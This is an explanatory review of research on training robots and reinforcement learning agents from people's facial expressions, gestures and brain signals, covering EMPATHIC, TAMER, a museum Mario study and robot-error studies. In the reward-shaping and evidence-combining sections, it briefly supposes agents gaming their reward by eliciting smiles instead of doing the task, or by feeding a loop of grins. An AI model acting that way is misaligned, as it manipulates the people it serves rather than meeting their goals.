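# Facial expressions, gestures and brain signals as reward for learning agents

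## What implicit feedback is and how it becomes a reward

A person who sees a robot vacuum cleaner get stuck under the same chair for the third time may scowl at it. An ordinary vacuum cleaner can't detect the scowl, but the scowl carries information about how well the machine is doing. Implicit feedback is evidence about the performance of an agent (any program or robot that chooses actions) from reactions that a person does not intend as instruction for the agent. Explicit feedback is evaluation that a person gives on purpose, such as by pressing a button or choosing the better of two outputs. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mentions the scowl at the vacuum cleaner, along with raised eyebrows at cruise control and rebukes to automatic doors.

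Feedback is explicit when a person intends it to teach the agent and implicit when they don't, whichever channel carries it. A spontaneous smile from someone watching a robot is implicit feedback, but the same smile is explicit if an experimenter has asked the person to train the robot by smiling, as in much of the older research on learning from faces. Some researchers use "implicit" more narrowly. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, reserve it for visible or audible social cues and call biological signals, such as brain activity and heart rate, "intrinsic". The wider sense of "implicit" covers both, and both pose much the same problem for a learning agent, which has to infer a judgement that nobody has stated.

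Researchers became interested in reactions largely because people who train an agent with buttons press them often at first and rarely later. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) gives this decline as a reason for using facial expressions. Fatigue is one explanation, though probably not the only one. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which an agent learns a model of a trainer's button presses and takes whichever action the model predicts will earn the most approval. When nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, most had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better.

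Reactions, by contrast, take no effort and continue for as long as a person watches and cares about the outcome. But Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to be less informative per minute than explicit feedback, and harder to interpret.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of the systems that use such reactions rely on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each time step the agent observes a state (for the vacuum cleaner: its position, its battery level, the output of its dirt sensor). It takes an action, such as turning left, and receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions in each state. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

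$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that comes third adds 0.81 to the return. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, which is how TAMER treats a trainer's approval.

Many agents keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and correct it after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give a standard rule, Q-learning:

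$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and a scowl counts as a reward of −1. One scowl then moves the estimate for "drive under the chair" from 0 to −0.1, and a few more make almost any other action preferable.

Normally a programmer writes the reward function by hand. This is easy for a board game but hard for a task like cleaning a flat without annoying the person who lives there, because only that person fully knows what the goal is.

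### From an event to a learning update

The vacuum cleaner's behaviour leads to a change in its policy through seven steps, each of which can fail: an event occurs, a person judges it, their body reacts, a sensor records the reaction, a decoder interprets the recording, the result becomes a number, and a learning update uses that number to change the policy.

Suppose the agent knocks over a plant. The person first has to notice. Participants in a laboratory watch the agent and little else, but people at home may be cooking or on the phone, a difference that Cui and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiment. The person then judges what happened, partly by what they expected of the agent. Knox and Stone conjecture, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. If so, the same action earns less approval later in training, and the agent is learning from a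 reward that keeps changing.

A person's bodily reaction is ambiguous even when their judgement is clear. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They also cite research that treats facial expressions partly as tools for influencing other people. If so, a person alone with a machine might show few of them. Li and colleagues warn that someone in an ordinary setting could also be smiling for reasons unrelated to the agent.

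Sensors also miss some implicit feedback. Li and colleagues had to discard recordings of people who covered their faces, talked or chewed gum. Some spontaneous expressions last less than half a second. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp, has good time resolution, but each electrode picks up many processes at once, so software has to filter the recording before it is usable.

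The decoder is a trained model that estimates from the recording how the person judged what happened. Many collections of face videos contain posed expressions, which people make on request and tend to exaggerate, so a decoder trained on them can miss slight, spontaneous expressions. A decoder may also work worse for kinds of people who rarely appear in its training data. Calibration, which means fitting the decoder to one person with labelled recordings of that person, should help, but it requires some of the effort that implicit feedback was supposed to save.

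Cui and colleagues call a decoder a reaction mapping when it outputs a quantity used in learning, such as the reward of an event. The simplest choice is +1 for a favourable reaction and −1 for an unfavourable one, but this gives a toppled plant the same penalty as a missed crumb. Finer values are possible, though Poole and Lee note that good ones depend on the task and are hard to pick.

Decoding mistakes add noise to the reward, and their effect on learning depends on whether they are random or systematic. If good actions should earn 1 and bad ones −1, a decoder that is right three times out of four for both gives good actions an average reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and bad ones −0.5. Good actions still earn more on average, but the agent needs more repetitions to find them. A decoder that regularly mistakes a look of concentration for anger does more damage, because repetition does not average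 that error away.

The learning update can go wrong even with a perfect decoder. Broekens (2011), in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, stresses that people mix judgments of what a robot has done with anticipation and attempts to guide what it does next. If someone grimaces as a robot vacuum cleaner rolls towards a plant, they are reacting to what might happen next, so it would be a mistake to treat the grimace as a penalty for the previous action.

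### Three uses of a decoded reaction

In the most direct design, the decoded reaction is the only reward. The agent needs no hand-written reward function, but its behaviour depends entirely on the person and the decoder.

Reward shaping is more cautious. The task keeps its own reward, and the decoded reaction comes on top to speed up learning:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{human}}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the reactions count. If it is too small they hardly help, and if it is too large the agent can do better by collecting smiles than by finishing the task. (The word "shaping" has an older sense, from animal training, of rewarding successive approximations to a target behaviour. Knox and Stone use it that way, and TAMER leaves the task's own reward out altogether.)

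The third use treats reactions as evidence about a hidden reward function. Cui and colleagues assume that the person has a reward function in mind, which the agent cannot see, and that this function makes some reactions more likely than others. The agent tries to maximize its return under this function. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's software starts with a probability of 0.5 that its owner minds it passing close to the cat's bowl. An owner who minds would frown at such a pass with probability 0.6, and one who does not would frown with probability 0.2, for other reasons. After one frown, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 that the owner minds. After a second, independent frown, the probability is 0.9.

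In the first two designs, a smile itself counts as reward, so an agent maximising reward has an incentive to elicit reactions by any means that works. In the third, the agent treats a smile only as evidence about the task, at least as long as the model of how people react is roughly right.

### Early systems

One of the earliest examples, described by Broekens, is a museum tour-guide robot from 1999 that used the number of people present as its learning signal. Broekens's doctoral thesis, *Affect and Learning* (2007), introduced facial expressions as a signal. A human observer acted as parent to a simulated robot "child" and made approving or disapproving faces at a camera. Software classified each expression as positive or negative and added the result to the robot's ordinary reward. The robot learned its task faster than one without an observer. Li and colleagues point out that the system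 used fixed values for the expressions and needed nine stickers on the observer's face to recognise them. The faster learning is good evidence that a signal from a face can work as reward shaping, but weaker evidence about implicit feedback, because the observer approved and disapproved on purpose.

*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (2016) describes a robot that played a language game with children on a tablet. The robot adapted how it motivated each child, using a reward that combined the child's engagement and valence (how positive or negative their expressions were), both measured automatically from the face. In 2020, Cui and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, their system was the first to attempt learning from people who had not been told to teach or react. The tutor makes that claim debatable, although the children's mood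 was part of its goal and it did not have to work out an unknown task from that mood. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) continues this line of research on robots.

### Delay

People's reactions are delayed, so an agent that acts quickly has already taken other actions by the time a reaction appears. Suppose an agent acts every 0.5 seconds and action 0 causes a smile that peaks 2 seconds later. The smile peaks just as action 4 begins, so a naive learner credits action 4 instead of action 0. Learning from discounted returns does not fix this. At $\gamma = 0.9$, action 0 receives only 0.66 of the smile's value, while action 4, which did not cause the smile, receives all of it.

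One fix is to shift the credit back by a typical delay, here 2 seconds. This credits the right action when a person takes exactly 2 seconds to smile, but if the same person later takes 3 seconds, the credit goes to action 2 instead.

The other repair spreads the credit over a window. Knox and Stone describe the delay by a probability density $f$ and give each action the probability that it was the target:

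$$c_k = \int_{u_k}^{v_k} f(x)\,dx$$

Here $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the shortest and longest delays at which action $k$ could have caused the reaction. Action 0 lasts from 0 to 0.5 seconds, so for a smile at 2 seconds, $u_0$ is 1.5 seconds and $v_0$ is 2 seconds. If every delay between 1 and 3 seconds is equally likely, action 0 gets a quarter of the credit.

| Action | Starts at | Naive credit | Shifted by 2 s | Spread over 1 to 3 s |
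|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.0 s | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −0.5 s | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 (the cause) | 0 s | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 s | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 s | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Spreading the credit for each smile over neighbouring actions should reveal the real cause after many smiles, because the cause recurs while the other actions tend to differ from one smile to the next. For any single smile, though, three quarters of the credit goes to actions that didn't cause it.

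The width of the window depends on the signal. For button presses in a task with an action about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone spread the credit evenly over delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, assuming that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds. Facial reactions are slower, and their timing varies more. Cui and colleagues found that frowns and nods tended to begin about 1.5 seconds after the event, and that reactions in general clustered anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Because people anticipate events, a window for facial reactions may have to extend in both directions. Brain responses can be much faster. The error-related potential, a brief EEG response to perceiving an error, has its main peaks within about half a second, according to Poole and Lee.

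### Measuring a decoder

Suppose a person watches a robot make 100 moves and judges 20 of them to be mistakes. A decoder flags 15 of the 20 mistakes and 16 of the 80 good moves.

- Accuracy is the share of all moves that the decoder classifies correctly: (15 + 64) / 100, or 79%.
- Sensitivity is the share of mistakes that it catches: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of good moves that it leaves alone: 64 of 80, or 80%.
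- AUC (area under the curve) applies to decoders that give each move a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake scores higher than a randomly chosen good move, so an AUC of 0.8 means the right order in 80 of 100 such pairs, and 0.5 is guessing.
- Kendall's tau compares two rankings: the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. If a decoder ranks three events correctly except for one swap of neighbours, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones −1, and random ones 0 on average.

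Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread when mistakes are rare. A decoder that never flags anything would score 80% here, one point more than the decoder in the example, but an agent would learn nothing from it. The example decoder flags 31 moves, 16 of which were fine, so more than half of the agent's penalties would be for good moves.

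## Learning a driving game's rewards from spectators' faces

Cui and colleagues built EMPATHIC, a system that treats people's reactions as evidence about a reward function that the agent cannot see. It is probably the fullest attempt to learn a task from people who were not asked to teach. Spectators watched a small driving game, and software used their facial expressions to estimate which events were good and which were bad. It did modestly better than guessing on an easy version of the problem.

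### A reward function that only the person knows

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). This is a list of the possible states $S$ and actions $A$, the probabilities $T$ with which actions lead from one state to another, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states, the discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward function $R$. Cui and colleagues replace the reward function with three new items:

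$$\langle S, A, T, R^{H}, X^{H}, \Xi, d_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$R^H$ is the hidden reward function of the person $H$. The agent receives observations from the set $X^H$, such as video frames of a face, instead of rewards. These observations need not be synchronized with its actions. The observation function $\Xi$ gives the probability of each observation, given the agent's behavior so far and $R^H$.

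If the agent knew $\Xi$, it could infer $R^H$ with Bayes' rule. Nobody knows $\Xi$, so most of the work is building a decoder to use in its place. Cui and colleagues also assume that $R^H$ stays fixed, while reactions may change with the person's expectations. Someone who has watched a taxi miss four passengers might hardly react when it misses a fifth, even though that passenger is worth as much as the first.

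EMPATHIC has two stages. In the first, researchers pick a task whose rewards they know and give spectators a reason to want the agent to succeed. They label recordings of the spectators' reactions with the known rewards and train a mapping from reactions to rewards. In the second stage, they use the mapping to interpret reactions to an agent that has no access to its rewards. The mapping's only input is the spectator's face and head, not the game state or the agent's action, so in principle it can work with a different task.

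### The game and its spectators

In the driving game Robotaxi, a yellow bus moves around an 8-by-8 grid and can go straight, turn left or turn right at each step. It gains 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. Other moves score zero. The map holds at most two objects of each type, and when the bus drives onto one, another of the same type appears elsewhere two steps later. An episode lasts 200 steps.

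Cui and colleagues made the taxi drive badly on purpose. After each pickup or collision, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and then took a nearly shortest path to one. At every step it also had a 10% chance of choosing again. They added these changes of plan because they guessed that a taxi that violated expectations would draw more reactions.

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students with an average age of 20, drove a taxi themselves in a practice game and then watched three episodes each in an isolated room. They started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 per episode to lease the taxi, and gained or lost a dollar for every point it gained or lost. The instructions said their reactions would be "recorded for research purposes" and did not mention any learning agent.

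The reactions were therefore implicit feedback, but the study took steps to provoke them. The chips made gains and losses tangible. The researchers also let spectators choose how their vehicle looked, hoping this would make them care more. People who know a camera is recording their reactions may also behave differently from people at home.

### What the researchers could read in the faces

Before relying on a network to infer rewards from the spectators' faces, the six researchers tried it themselves. Each watched one shortened episode from each of the 17 spectators, with coloured blocks hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three colours by reward. Their mean Kendall's tau scores were 0.569, 0.294, 0.255, 0.216, 0.098 and −0.176, averaging 0.209. This average means that they put about 60% of pairs of objects in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

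Only the best of the six, who judged about 78% of pairs correctly, was clearly above chance (p = 0.004, against a threshold of 0.0083 after correcting for six tests). The faces do seem to contain the information, but most of the six struggled to extract it, even though they had helped design the experiment.

The researchers identified seven gestures that had helped them: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Two of the researchers then marked where each gesture began and ended in the videos, without seeing the game. Frowns tended to follow bad events, and nods tended to follow good ones. Smiles were common but not closely linked to either kind of event. It would therefore have been a mistake here to treat smiles as approval, as several earlier systems had done, including one that steered an agent towards predicted smiles.

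For most gestures, the pattern of reactions also looked very similar around 1-point and 5-point losses, so a frown could show that something bad had happened without showing how bad it was.

### From video to reward classes

OpenFace 2.0, an open-source program for analysing faces, processed the video at 30 frames a second. For each frame it estimated the head's position and angle and the activation of facial action units, which are standardised muscle movements such as lowering the brow or raising the corners of the lips.

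The pipeline first subtracted a running average from the head pose to remove the effect of where a person sat. Because a nod spans multiple frames, it then applied a Fourier transform to the last 50 frames, which breaks a movement down into oscillations of different frequencies. If someone nods twice a second, the up-and-down angle of the head has a strong component at two cycles per second, while a head shake produces a similar component in the left-to-right angle.

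The pipeline then merged groups of neighbouring frames, keeping the highest value of each feature, so that the network's input could cover a longer stretch of video. The input was a window from $k$ merged frames before an event to $\ell$ merged frames after it. The researchers let their automatic search try windows that began before the event, in case spectators reacted in anticipation. The search selected $k = 0$ and $\ell = 12$, so the final window began at the event and excluded any reaction that ended earlier, such as a wince before a crash.

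From this window the network estimated the probabilities of three reward classes: +6, −1 and −5. Training minimised a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{class}) - \lambda_1 \log p(\text{sign}) + \lambda_2 \lVert a - o \rVert$$

The first term penalises a low probability for the correct class. The second, with a weight of 2, penalises a low probability for the correct sign, so confusing +6 with −5 is penalised more than confusing −1 with −5. In the third, $a$ is the researchers' gesture annotations and $o$ is the network's predictions of them. Learning to predict the annotations pushes the network towards features that people found useful, which helps when there are only 51 episodes to learn from.

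Cui and colleagues found that performance got worse when they removed the annotation task, the head movements or the action units from this design. A network that learned directly from the raw video did no better than always predicting the overall frequency of each class, perhaps because of too little data and tuning.

They also tried to predict other quantities from the reactions, including whether an action was optimal, how much return would follow it and how surprising it was. All of these networks memorised the training data and failed on new recordings. One likely reason is that neighbouring time steps show almost the same face but can have different labels. Non-zero rewards mostly avoid this problem because they tend to have steps without a reward between them. The failure to predict the other quantities is a limitation because an agent that plans ahead would benefit from feedback on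 how promising its current course is.

### Adding up the evidence

One reaction says little, so the agent combines many. It has to find out which of the three rewards belongs to which of the three objects, and there are six possible rankings. After an event $q$ and a reaction $x$, the agent updates the probability of each ranking $m$:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two possible rankings and that both are equally likely at first. Ranking A is the true one. Ranking B swaps two of its rewards, so that roadblocks earn +6 and passengers earn −1.

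| Event | Network's probabilities for +6, −1, −5 | Support for A | Support for B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 to 1 |
| Taxi picks up a passenger | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 to 1 |
| Taxi hits a roadblock | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 to 1 |

The passenger is a +6 event under A, to which the network assigns a probability of 0.6, and a −1 event under B, to which it assigns 0.2. The reaction to the roadblock is much less clear, but it still raises the odds in favor of A from 3:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8.

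Bayes' rule requires the probability of the reaction given the reward, but the network outputs the probability of the reward given the reaction. Using the network's output in its place works if the three rewards are about equally common in the training data, which should be roughly true here because the taxi chose its targets at random.

A more serious problem is that the rule treats every reaction as new evidence. If a spectator grins through the whole episode and the network interprets each grin as a probable +6, the agent will assign a value of +6 to whatever it hits most often. If it acts on that estimate, it will hit the same kind of object even more often and receive more grins.

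Cui and colleagues used recorded reactions to test whether the method could recover from a poor starting belief. It reached the true ranking from four of six starting beliefs. Recovery was hardest from a 90% belief in the ranking that swaps the two penalties, as one would expect if people react to both in much the same way.

### How well it worked

The researchers held back one episode of recorded reactions from each of the 17 spectators and had the network rank the rewards from it. The network did significantly better than random ranking (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 when trained without the gesture annotations). In a separate run on episodes that the researchers had judged themselves, the network mostly had trouble with the same people as the researchers did, so some faces probably carry little information for anyone. All 17 people had also contributed training data, so these tests do not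 show how well the network would do with strangers.

Ten new people watched a taxi that learned from their reactions as it drove. It started by treating all six rankings as equally likely, and at each point followed a nearly optimal policy for the ranking that seemed most probable. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and ran the sessions in their homes, without pay or a practice game.

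In 9 of the 10 sessions, the taxi scored better than a random policy. This is fairly easy to do, because a taxi that hits all three kinds of object equally often scores zero on average (6 − 1 − 5 = 0). In 7 of the 10, the most probable ranking at the end was one that leads to optimal behaviour. If that means either of the two rankings that put passengers first, guessing would succeed a third of the time, and would produce 7 or more successes out of 10 only about 2% of the time. However, the agent gave those two rankings a high probability in only three sessions.

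Cui and colleagues suspect that the lack of pay and practice made these results worse. This seems plausible, but friends of the researchers may also have watched more closely, or shown more emotion on their faces, than strangers would have.

Fourteen of the original spectators also watched a different task, in which a robot arm was supposed to put aluminium cans into a recycling bin. They earned $2 for each can and lost $1 for each wrong item. Each person saw seven of the arm's eight pre-programmed movements, which all lasted under 20 seconds. The researchers used the Robotaxi data to train a version of the network that only separated good from bad. They averaged its output over each movement and then over everyone who had watched that movement.

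The resulting ranking of the eight movements correlated with their true returns (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). The three highest-scoring movements involved a can, but another movement with a can came sixth, behind ones with a red bottle and a brown box. I find this the most encouraging result because the network had never been trained on reactions to a robot arm. But the score pools the faces of up to 14 people, and a robot in someone's kitchen would usually see only one or two.

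In all of these tests, the spectators had nothing to do but watch, and each reward came just as the taxi or the arm did something visible. The taxi also had information about which moments mattered, so it never had to distinguish a reaction to its driving from a reaction to a text message. Learning from delayed consequences would be harder still. If a household robot puts a damp towel in a cupboard, nobody frowns until they find the mould, and by then the robot is doing something else.

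### Earlier ways of putting a value on an expression

Earlier systems mostly relied on posed expressions, which are easier to decode. EMPATHIC also differs from them in learning the value of each expression from a game with known rewards. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) instead fixed the values in advance, counting a happy face as +1 and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one as −1.

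Their agent keeps two estimates for every action. $\hat{Q}$ is the long-term return from the task's own reward, and $\hat{H}$ is the feedback that the person is likely to give. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\,[\,\alpha_q \hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h \hat{H}(s,a)\,]$$

Both weights start at 1, but $\alpha_h$ shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at every step. It is 0.37 after 10,000 steps and below 0.01 after 50,000. The person's reactions guide early exploration but later have little effect, which limits the damage if the fixed values are wrong. However, the task needs a reward of its own.

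Most of the evidence for DQN-TAMER comes from simulated people, programs that gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its goal and −1 otherwise. When this feedback came up to two steps late, adding it directly to the task's reward no longer helped, but DQN-TAMER still learned faster than the alternatives. Real faces were used only in a demonstration with a small robot car in a maze. The classifier got the sign of the feedback wrong about 15% of the time, and Arakawa and colleagues report that the car learned well anyway. This is plausible because random errors slow learning without misdirecting it, but they give no measured comparison with a car trained without facial feedback.

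In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had an agent learn the value of a user's facial expressions from the user's button presses. The agent had to choose the right grip for an object on a screen, in a task they modelled on a prosthetic hand. Each press gave the agent a reward of −5 and sent the hand back to the start. The agent tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth and learned which expressions tended to come before a press.

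In the hardest version, with a new object in every episode, the agent needed about 137 presses over 15 episodes, while an agent without access to the face needed about 624. This difference comes from a single well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible. The comparison agent was also at a disadvantage, because it recognised objects only by their identity and never saw the same one twice. When there were only two grips to choose from, the comparison agent did better than the agent that used the face.

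The face-valuing agent had no information about the object or its current grip. It learned to switch grips until the user looked pleased and then to move forward. This works with any object, but the agent never learns which grip suits which object, so the user has to keep watching and reacting. EMPATHIC's taxi, by contrast, forms a belief about the rewards that it could keep using after the spectator leaves.

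### Later work from the same line of research

Qiping Zhang, one of EMPATHIC's two lead authors, later studied people who interact with a robot directly. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), 40 participants sat for a robot photographer that told jokes, asked them to smile and sometimes turned its camera away. They then watched recordings of the session and rated each of the robot's actions from 1 to 7 for proficiency, social appropriateness and entertainment. A portrait session has no known rewards like those in Robotaxi, so these ratings take their place.

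A network predicted the ratings of people it had not trained on, using their facial reactions and the type of action the robot had taken. Its predictions for proficiency were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly less than those of a baseline that always predicted the average rating. It did not significantly beat that baseline for the other two qualities. The action type may explain part of the advantage for proficiency, since turning the camera away is a poor move for a photographer regardless of the sitter's expression.

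In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) released the photographer recordings together with a larger set, in which 72 people played six games of Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot and rated its play with key presses. The researchers measured expressiveness by adding up the activation of all facial action units. People reacted more strongly the first time the robot came over to help on their side of the screen in game 3 than the third time in game 4. Reactions were weaker still in games 5 and 6, but part of that drop could be because the robot helped less often in those games and only at the end.

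With the photographer, expressiveness also declined over the session, but only slightly, and it rose within each series of actions that led up to a photo. The decline matters for a reaction mapping like EMPATHIC's, which uses a short window after each event and no record of how expressive the person was earlier. If someone's face becomes calmer as they get used to the robot, such a mapping could misclassify the change as indifference. Candon and colleagues therefore recommend that future models account for the interaction's history.

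## How much people show: a museum experiment and a study of robot mistakes

EMPATHIC's network ranked rewards better than chance, but its evidence came from fewer than 30 people who had little to do except watch. Two larger studies differ on how much people's faces show. At a museum in Amsterdam, software could often distinguish approval from disapproval in the faces of people it had not been trained on. At Ghent University, neither software nor human raters could tell from people's faces when a robot had said something those people considered a mistake.

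### Faces at the moment of a key press

Li and colleagues recruited 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, at the NEMO science museum to train agents in Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. Visitors came in groups of up to four, typically families or friends. Each sat at their own table, facing away from the others, and had 15 minutes to train a TAMER agent with two keys, one worth +1 and the other −1. A camera on the screen filmed their face. The researchers kept data from 498 people after excluding some who misunderstood the instructions, pressed keys at random or interrupted their relatives.

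The experiment varied whether trainers were told that happy and sad expressions would count as positive and negative feedback in addition to key presses, and whether their screen showed a leaderboard with the first names and latest scores of everyone in their group. In all four conditions, only the key presses trained the agents, because decoding faces accurately in real time was too hard in a museum.

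The researchers later cut the videos into two-second clips, from one second before each key press to one second after it. There were 107,395 positive and 99,702 negative presses. The researchers trained a network to predict from each clip which key the person had pressed, and they always tested it on people who were not in its training data.

| Told that expressions count? | Leaderboard? | Accuracy on positive presses | Accuracy on negative presses | Overall accuracy |
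|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Yes | No | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| No | Yes | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing scored 50% or 51%. Trainers who believed that their expressions counted moved their mouths more, probably because they were exaggerating, so their faces were giving explicit feedback. For implicit feedback, accuracy was 66% without a leaderboard and 73% with one. The leaderboard made almost the whole face more active, even though nobody had asked trainers to show more, and it raised accuracy more than the instruction about expressions did. This suggests that people show more when they care about the result. However, a live system would also pick up reactions to the leaderboard itself, such as a grimace at being overtaken.

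Centring the clips on key presses made the task easier because the network did not have to detect whether a person was judging the agent. The accuracy figures also apply only to moments when people pressed a key, and in all four conditions people pressed keys much less often later in training.

### Why accurate guesses taught Mario so little

Li and colleagues used a simulation to test whether an agent could learn from faces. They took each recorded training session, replaced every key press with the network's guess of +1 or −1, and trained a new agent on the result. For comparison, they trained other agents on the original key presses, on random feedback, and on the key presses reduced to positive or negative, which is what a perfect decoder would produce. Each agent played 20 test games every 200 steps, up to 2,800 steps.

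In three of the four conditions, the agents that learned from predicted feedback did only a little better than those that learned from random feedback. In the condition with both the instruction and the leaderboard, the agents that learned from predicted feedback reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for the perfect decoder. Both scores are low for a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level.

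Noise explains part of this. With neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, an action that deserved +1 received an average reward of 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, and one that deserved −1 received −0.38. The difference was 0.62, compared with 1.08 in the most accurate condition and 2 for a perfect decoder. If the decoder's mistakes were independent, an agent would need roughly four times as many repetitions in the first condition as in the most accurate one to tell good actions from bad with the same confidence.

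But the leaderboard alone gave a difference of 0.90, fairly close to 1.08, and agents in that condition still barely beat random feedback. This may be because the network misread some trainers in the same way each time, so its mistakes were not independent.

The simulation also had problems that have little to do with faces. Trainers usually taught Mario to run to the right first, which is how to finish a level. Many then taught more complex behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns no points. Mario had to unlearn some of his running, and scores fell. Agents that learned from the original key presses recovered, because each press was weighted by how likely it was to refer to a given action. Agents that learned from plain +1s and −1s did not, even when every sign was correct. Li and colleagues therefore suggest predicting a graded value instead of just a sign.

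The new agents also learned from states and actions that the original agent had produced, so no trainer could react when a new agent picked up a bad habit from a wrong guess. A live experiment could therefore go better than the simulation, although expressions unrelated to Mario would make it harder.

### Mistakes that people notice but do not show

In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) analysed 240 conversations between 40 people and Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Each person had six conversations, in which the robot explained recipes and asked questions. The researchers scripted everything the robot said and planted four kinds of mistakes: it interrupted, gave too much information, gave too little, or made irrelevant comments.

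After replying to each of the robot's utterances, participants pressed a button to say whether the utterance had been a mistake. This recorded the participants' own judgement, whereas earlier studies had mostly relied on outside annotators or assumed that people noticed every planted error. Janssens and colleagues divided the conversations into 2,600 exchanges, and participants had marked 27.2% of them as mistakes.

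The decoder picked out the three moments with the most facial movement in a video of the participant's face and passed them to a network that classified the exchange. The researchers tried several versions, but none did better than guessing on new people. The best had an AUC of 0.48. An earlier study, which used head and shoulder movements to detect a robot's errors during a LEGO task, reached 0.66.

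To find out whether the decoder was at fault, Janssens and colleagues retrained the same design on 139 short clips they had collected from Tenor, an online library of animated images. Each clip showed either an obviously confused face or a neutral one. The retrained decoder reached an AUC of 0.78, so the design can learn to recognise some facial expressions. But the original decoder may still have missed the important moments in the longer conversation videos. In a check on 20 exchanges, its method of picking moments found only 30 of the 49 that the researchers had marked by hand. The original decoder also had only about 1,750 exchanges to learn from, compared with the museum study's 207,000 clips.

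Human raters did just as badly, although neither problem applies to them. Seventeen people watched 20 complete exchanges without sound. The participants had marked six of these exchanges as mistakes. On average, the raters identified 50% of the mistakes but also flagged 41% of the exchanges that had gone well. Their accuracy was 56%, while answering "no mistake" every time would have given 70%. They also agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

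Six mistakes is a small sample, and sound would probably have helped the raters. Even so, the most likely explanation for both failures is that people often noticed the robot's mistakes without showing it in a way others could recognise. Janssens and colleagues suggest several reasons. Participants probably expected mistakes, the mistakes had no consequences for them, and the robot never reacted to their displeasure. The button may also have removed the need to show displeasure. That would be a problem for this research, because giving people a button, the best way to learn what they think, could make their faces less informative. But the museum trainers also had buttons, and their faces were still somewhat informative.

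### Filmed accidents and a coffee robot

Physical accidents seem to draw clearer reactions. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, showed people 30 short videos: ten of robots failing, ten of humans failing and ten in which nothing went wrong. One showed a robot falling over while playing football. Viewers wore NeckFace, a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks, while an ordinary camera filmed them from the front. One network converted the infrared images into 52 measures of facial movement and three head angles, and another classified short sequences of these measurements as neutral or as a reaction to failure.

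The researchers analysed data from 25 of the 30 participants, excluding the rest for reasons such as badly adjusted cameras and large earrings that shook in front of the lenses. When tested on people whose reactions were not in its training data, the classifier was right 65.8% of the time with the neckband and 60.6% with facial measurements from the ordinary camera. These results are modest, since always answering "neutral" would have been right about 58% of the time.

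Accuracy with the neckband rose to 84.7% when the classifier trained on 5% of the data from the person being tested. The researchers chose that 5% at random from the whole session, so the training data may have included parts of the same reactions that appeared in the test. Calibrating on one set of mistakes and testing on another would be closer to real use and might give a lower figure. Even the people "new" to the classifier had spent about five minutes copying facial movements so the neckband could adapt to them.

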